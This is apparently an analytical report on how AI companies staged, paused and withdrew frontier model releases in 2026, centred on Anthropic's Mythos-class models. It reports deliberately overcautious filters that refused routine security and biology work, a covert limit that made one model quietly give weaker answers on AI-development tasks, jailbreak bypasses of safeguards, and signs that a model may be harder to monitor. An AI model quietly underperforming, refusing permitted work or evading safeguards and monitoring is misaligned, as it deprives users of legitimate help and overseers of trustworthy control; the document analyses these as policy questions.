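The pause on general release covers new frontier models. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. CyberScoop quotes Amodei as writing that the pause would last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers" and had pushed back some launches.

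Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The limit addresses what the model might do by itself as well as what people might ask it to do, so better filters alone would not be enough to lift it.

The third restriction applies to a model that does not exist yet. Anthropic postponed *pretraining*, the first and longest phase of training, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. It moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to other projects, including alignment. The delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei said it could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest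 AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) adds that no particular incident prompted the delay.

The condition for release is the clearest of the three because it specifies what has to improve. Anthropic already tests its classifiers by paying people to get past them, so it could publish the result a new version must reach, such as the hours of skilled effort it must withstand. An outside evaluator could then check whether the company had met the condition. It is much harder to check whether the company is "satisfied" with progress by January, and the prospect of an idle computing cluster may lead it to accept less progress. But the transfer of staff suggests that the training delay has a purpose beyond waiting.

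### Who holds the decision

In each of these cases the company formally made the decision, but outsiders had different amounts of influence:

| Case | Who decided | Influence of outsiders | Condition for going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI | Evaluators could examine its systems and report weaknesses | Stronger isolation and monitoring, and for the largest run more evidence of alignment |
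| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | The government tested the model and approved early customers | No concerns from further testing |
| Anthropic's pause on release | Anthropic | Evaluators inside the company could study its practices | Better misuse classifiers |

A company knows its model best and can stop it fastest. But it also has the strongest reason to advance, and it can change any conditions it set itself.

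An outside evaluator earns nothing from the launch itself, but none of the evaluators in these cases had a veto, and they depend on the company for access. In November OpenAI began a trial with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Altman had promised access like an employee's, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive. An evaluator who can't see the evidence can't judge whether a company has met its conditions.

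Only a state can impose the same rule on every company, which would remove much of the pressure from rivals. Amodei wants a law that allows the government to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. CyberScoop reports that he suggested a federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted. The GPT-5.6 case shows that the present arrangement lacks published criteria, a deadline, a way to appeal and an official who accepts responsibility for the decision, all of which such a law would have to add.

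Different people can hold the power to stop a release and the power to advance it. A company should be able to halt a model immediately without approval, because waiting would prolong the harm. Government rules for all companies could require it to get an outside evaluator's agreement before it takes a step it can't undo or advances a model above a high threshold. Evaluators would sometimes wrongly hold back a useful model, so companies would need a way to challenge their decisions.

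## A case followed step by step: Anthropic's Mythos-class models in 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic considered one of its models too dangerous to release to the general public. By November it was selling a stronger successor with filters to anyone, and a less filtered version to vetted organisations. Anthropic calls these models *Mythos-class*. They are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and the later ones are also strong in biology.

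| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Mythos Preview becomes available | About 50 partners |
| 2 June | More partners get the same model | About 150 organisations |
| 9 June | Fable 5, with strict filters | Everyone |
| 9 June | Mythos 5, without the cyber filters | Existing partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws both models | Everyone |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns | Over 100 US companies and agencies |
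| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with an extra filter | Everyone |
| 7 August | Narrower biology filter | Users of Fable 5 |
| 21 August | Mythos 5 runs inside a security product | Business customers, who see only the results |
| 1 September | Versions 5.1 | Everyone (Fable), vetted users (Mythos) |
| 9 November | Versions 5.2 | Everyone (Fable), vetted users (Mythos) |

Fable and Mythos versions with the same number are the same model. Fable has filters on dangerous subjects, and Mythos lacks some of them.

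### Fifty partners, then two hundred

Anthropic released Mythos Preview through *Project Glasswing*, a programme meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers get a comparable model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) names Microsoft, Nvidia and Google among the first members. Anthropic kept the model from everyone else because of what it could do. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*, the model found 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, and AISI reported that it was the first AI model to complete a 32-step network intrusion exercise.

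Anthropic hoped to eventually offer the same abilities to everybody. It later restated its condition for doing so as having safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", and it set no numerical threshold.

The main figure Anthropic published from the first stage measures benefit. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June, which is about 200 per partner, or well over 1,000 a week. The count comes from Anthropic alone, and the post doesn't say how many of the flaws had been fixed.

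It says that verifying flaws, reporting them to the people responsible and distributing repairs now take longer than finding them. If partners found 1,200 flaws a week and maintainers could repair only 400, for example, 6,400 known flaws would be unrepaired after eight weeks, and anyone who stole the list would not need the model to find them.

The backlog is a reason to be careful about adding partners who only find flaws. Many of the roughly 150 organisations that joined on 2 June maintain software that others depend on, so they can fix flaws as well as find them. They came from more than 15 countries and industries including power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) notes that Anthropic declined to name the new partners.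 However, SiliconANGLE repeats a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those given access.

Each new partner first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Unauthorised people reportedly used Mythos Preview, but Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied this in its posts on the expansion and the June launch, so the reports remain unverified. The risk of unauthorised access does grow with the number of partners. If each partner has an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200.

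Because Anthropic had chosen all these users for their trustworthiness, it needed separate evidence about its filters before a public release.

### Fable 5 and the price of a safety margin

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". It released Fable 5 seven days later. The release can be reconciled with the earlier post because the post described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, and at launch Anthropic accepted filters that were strong but imprecise.

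When Fable's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic calls this a *fallback* and tells the user when it happens. The filters also screen for *distillation*, in which a rival collects a model's answers to train a model of its own.

Anthropic had run an external bug bounty in which people spent over 1,000 hours without finding a *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. If every hour was equally likely to succeed, this result is compatible, by the rule of three, with up to three discoveries per 1,000 hours. At that rate, attackers who together spent 10,000 hours a week could find up to 30 a week.

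Hours of testing are a crude measure because testers' skill varies so much. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief period of testing, and Anthropic launched without settling whether one could be found. One outside partner tried single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none. This is good evidence about casual misusers, but weaker evidence about people who invent their own methods.

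For biology, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concluded that the model was below the threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but that this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so it sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

**The safety margin.** Anthropic deliberately set the filters to stop requests that were probably harmless, and made this margin much wider than in any earlier launch. An invented example shows what a wider margin costs. Suppose a million requests include 100 harmful ones:

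| Filter | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 90 | 2,000 |
| Wide margin | 98 | 20,000 |

The wide margin stops eight more harmful requests and 18,000 more harmless ones, or 2,250 harmless requests for each harmful one. If a refusal costs a customer $1 of lost work, the wide margin is worthwhile only if each extra harmful request would have done more than $2,250 of damage on average. If the customer instead gets a slightly worse answer from Opus 4.8 and loses only 10 cents, that threshold falls to $225. The fallback therefore makes a wide margin much cheaper, but only for work that the weaker model can do.

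Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. This is the company's own early figure, and an average can hide large differences between groups of users. If 4% of sessions concern security or biology, and the filters catch all of those plus 1% of the rest, the total is still just under 5%. People in a few professions would then hardly be able to use the model for their work, though most users would notice nothing. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told the security news outlet CSO that Fable 5 had sent his routine tasks in incident response and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, had warned that the filters would be "deliberately more conservative" at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

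**What Anthropic watched.** Since 9 June, Anthropic has kept all requests to Mythos-class models and the models' answers for 30 days by default, including those of business customers who previously had stricter privacy terms. It promised not to train models on this data and to log every time a person views it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that consumer subscriptions already had a retention period, so the change affected businesses.

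Keeping records for 30 days gives Anthropic enough time to link suspicious requests to one another, but little time to trace an attack to its source. If half of all attacks were discovered within 60 days, half of the rest within the next 60, and so on, only about 29% would be discovered before Anthropic deleted the records.

One restriction, unlike the others, was hidden from users. When Fable 5 detected work on building frontier AI models, it gave a weaker answer. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and disclosed it in a paragraph of the 319-page system card. Researchers found the paragraph within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the practice "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling it "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised within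 a day or so and switched to a fallback that users could see.

Besides raising a question of honesty, hidden limits make monitoring harder. The people a filter wrongly blocks are the best source of information about false alarms, and they can't report a restriction they don't know about. Anthropic warned that the visible version might produce more false alarms while it refined the filter, but users could now report them.

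### The withdrawal of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Customers could still use its other models.

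The government acted on national-security grounds, fearing that hostile actors could get past the guardrails, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Researchers at Amazon had reported a bypass, after which Fable 5 identified several software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Bove also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

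In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic replied that the order gave no details of the concern and that the flaws were minor and already known. It argued that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all frontier releases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

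This is an argument about the step effect. If anyone could get the same help elsewhere, the bypass added almost nothing to the risk. I find the argument strong for the flaws in Amazon's report, but those were only the flaws the researchers happened to show, and someone more determined might use the same bypass to get harder results. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models and reached only into the safety margin. News accounts such as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* repeat the test results from Anthropic's post.

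Experts outside the company partly support both positions. AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak made it reasonable to fear that a more serious bypass was possible. But Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That would be strong evidence if CAISI had published it. Jonathan Iwry's complaint about a "backdoor licensing regime" concerned the government's procedure, so one could agree with it and still think the bypass was dangerous. Amazon's researchers found the problem, but Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether they thought it justified a recall.

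The order was also poorly suited to the danger, because an American can use a bypass as easily as a foreigner can. Mythos 5 partners already had the model without its cyber filters, so a bypass gave them no new capabilities. Withdrawing Mythos 5 left defenders without the tool for two weeks.

A short withdrawal could still have been sensible. Suppose each day without the model does 1 unit of harm, and each day with a serious bypass in circulation would do 50. Withdrawing is worthwhile as long as the chance that the bypass is serious is above 2%. On the first evening, with little information, the government might reasonably have put the chance at 5%. If several days of testing then reduced that estimate to 0.5%, Fable 5 should have been restored at that point rather than after 19 days.

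### The return, and what the new filter showed

On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Bove puts the group at over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

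The main technical change was a new classifier, which blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases in Anthropic's tests. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. How much those answers help matters more than the percentage. The tests covered one known method, so they are weak evidence about methods that nobody has reported.

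The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic gave no figure for this increase, although it is needed to judge the tradeoff. Some users concluded that the model itself had become worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that outside benchmark testers took a day to show that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

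Anthropic was also changing subscribers' access to Fable 5 at the same time. Until 7 July, they could use only half of their weekly allowance on the model, and after that they had to pay for it separately. So a fall in flagged requests in the second week of July could reflect either the new classifier or lower use.

The episode did test the rollback. Anthropic showed that it could withdraw a hosted model from a very large number of people at once and restore it. It also learned that it might have to withdraw one within hours, for reasons outside its own plans and without a way to sort users by nationality.

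### A trigger that could have settled it

Anthropic and the government had not agreed beforehand how serious a bypass must be to justify a withdrawal. Afterwards Anthropic proposed a severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic would score each bypass on four criteria:

| Criterion | A high score means |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do far more than with tools that are already widely available |
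| Breadth | The same method works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes little effort |
| Discoverability | Other people can easily obtain the method |

Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary countermeasures against the most severe bypasses as soon as it confirmed their severity. It also set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock and a programme for researchers to submit their findings.

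The post doesn't explain how to combine the four scores. Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 3, and a bypass adds no capability but scores 3 on everything else. Adding the scores would give it an alarming 9 out of 12, while multiplying them would give it 0, which is closer to the truth. Scores also change over time, because a secret method becomes easy to obtain once somebody posts it online, and the capability gain shrinks as rival models improve.

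A scale is a trigger only if a particular score leads to a particular action. Suppose that in May the two sides had chosen 50 secret hacking tasks, of which the best freely available model could solve 20%. When someone reported a bypass, CAISI would use it on Fable 5 and run the tasks. If Fable solved 16 or more, Anthropic would withdraw it. Fable would reach 16 about 3% of the time if the bypass left it no better at the tasks than the freely available model, and about 90% of the time if its success rate were twice that model's, at 40%.

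While CAISI ran the tests, Anthropic could have widened the safety margin further and sent any request close to cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. This would have annoyed programmers but kept the model available for everyone else. The agreement would also need a deadline of perhaps three days, and a default if there is no result by then. Keeping the wider margin until CAISI finishes seems fair.

On the evidence Anthropic published, such a trigger probably would not have led to a withdrawal. The tasks would improve on Anthropic's own tests by including many that weaker models can't do. Pushing a model to its limits would be more informative than having it repeat the tasks in Amazon's report.

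The trigger could have settled only the technical disagreement. Anthropic and the administration had been in conflict since the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Lutnick's reference to US interests suggests that the talks were about more than the bypass. If the government wanted something else from Anthropic, a test score would not have satisfied it.

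### Loosening the filters

On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. It rewrote its rules for what to block, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in Anthropic's own testing. Fable 5 could now answer questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so professional biologists remained largely shut out.

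Anthropic estimated that starting with a very broad filter let it release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a precise one.

The 85% figure measures the benefit to customers, but not whether the narrower filter misses more dangerous requests. Suppose 1,000 fallbacks used to include 50 requests that Anthropic wanted to stop, and the new filter produces 150 fallbacks. If it still catches all 50, false alarms have fallen from 950 to 100. If it catches only 40, false alarms have fallen to 110 and ten dangerous requests get through. Fallbacks drop by 85% in both cases. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't give a rate. In the same month, it disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which shows that such misses can go unnoticed.

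Two weeks later Anthropic found another way to widen access. It announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their software through a product called Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't give the model instructions directly, which makes it much harder to steer the model towards an attack. A list of flaws in someone else's software could still help an attacker, so the arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they own.

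**Version 5.1.** On 1 September Anthropic released a model with stronger cyber abilities and an even wider safety margin, yet reported fewer false positives than at the launch of Fable 5. A more accurate filter could explain the drop, but it could also partly reflect a narrower definition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions defines a false positive as a use that the filter was *not intended* to block, which excludes harmless requests inside the deliberate margin. In June Anthropic had used the term for those requests as well.

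Counting all interventions avoids this problem. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Customers had been pressing for fewer interventions. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) also presents the safeguard changes as a response to customers.

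Even so, paddo reports that the cyber filters stepped in on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. As a result, he says, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work, in Anthropic's own comparison. He adds that every successful attack on the safeguards in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model. If so, the filters served their main purpose of keeping attackers away from the strongest model, but the weaker model needs protection too.

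Version 5.1 also lets everyone look for flaws in source code. Less than three months earlier, in June, Fable 5's discovery of a few flaws had contributed to a worldwide withdrawal. Making this help a normal feature fits Anthropic's claim that the June results were routine defensive work. It may also show how quickly standards shift once other models offer the same thing, as Anthropic's Opus 5 already did.

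The evidence on safety was mixed. Anthropic had found no bypass rated critical on its new severity scale. But it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also found weak evidence that the new model might be harder to monitor. A step that loosens some filters while confidence in monitoring falls deserves longer scrutiny than one that only loosens filters. The system card covers tests from before the release, when nobody outside Anthropic could yet have used the new settings at scale.

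**Version 5.2 and verification.** Anthropic at first chose Glasswing partners itself. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two programmes through which organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2: the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for biomedical researchers. This is *trusted access*, in which vetted users get abilities that the public doesn't. Biologists and security analysts need different filters removed, so having two programmes limits what each group can misuse.

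Access widened as the model became more dangerous. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, compared with 78.3% for its predecessor ten weeks earlier, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the same basic arrangement for the public version as in June, with flagged cyber requests going to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5.

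Anthropic had meanwhile made exceptions to the retention rule. Some eligible security customers who already had agreements that Anthropic keeps none of their data can continue under those terms with Mythos 5.2. The exception lasts until Anthropic finishes building a system that runs automated monitoring on records kept on the customer's own computers. These customers have passed vetting, but they use the version with the fewest filters, and if one of their accounts is stolen, Anthropic will have little data to investigate. Three weeks after the 5.2 release, Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not ready for them.

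### How much the staging achieved

The best-known result is the discovery of more than 10,000 serious flaws. The value of finding them depends on how many the defenders repaired before attackers had a comparable model, and on how many of those repaired flaws the attackers would otherwise have found and used. Neither figure is public. If defenders repaired 40% of 10,000 flaws in time and attackers would have used 10% of those, the head start kept attackers from using 400 flaws. If the shares were 10% and 1%, it kept them from using ten.

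Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 also makes the benefit of Mythos Preview harder to estimate. If weaker models can find many of the same flaws, the partners might have found some of the 10,000 without it. It would be inconsistent to credit the new model with every flaw defenders find but dismiss similar findings from a bypass because other models could have made them. Anthropic could run older models on a random sample of the flaws to estimate how many they would have found.

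The head start was also shorter than Anthropic had suggested. In June it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. By then OpenAI was showing GPT-5.6 to the government, and in September it released Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity. Partners who joined Glasswing in April had about five months before Astra's release, and those who joined in June had about three.

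Organisations outside the programme had no access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that some spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and 200 partners are at most about 0.1% of that number. Early access also gives a security company an advantage over its competitors, whatever Anthropic intends.

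The withdrawal made access more unequal between countries. Glasswing had just expanded to more than 15 countries when the government's order halted all access, and only US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in June. The technology site tbreak reports that Mythos 5.1 was also available only to a set of US organisations at launch. Verification programmes with an application form are fairer than private lobbying, but Anthropic still writes the criteria and, in practice, shares some decisions with one government.

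Most of what the public knows about the results comes from Anthropic. It is the only source for the number of flaws, the 5% of sessions with fallbacks, the 99% success rate against the reported bypass and the 85% cut in biology fallbacks. CAISI and AISI tested the safeguards, and their full results would be a better basis for judging them than Anthropic's summaries.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026, or kept it in-house until its filters were precise. The staggered access of the two waves of partners offers a partial substitute. From April to June, 50 organisations had the model and another 150 that would soon get it did not, so someone could compare how many old flaws each group still had in June. But Anthropic picked the first group partly for its importance, and large technology companies repair software faster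 than water utilities even without the model, so the model might not explain all of the difference.

A lottery would make a better comparison. When more applicants qualify for a verification programme than Anthropic can admit at once, it could draw lots among those with equally important software and admit the rest a few months later. A few hundred organisations might have too few break-ins to show a difference, but they would probably have enough unrepaired flaws to show one. Applicants who lost the draw would also know that lobbying had not decided the order.
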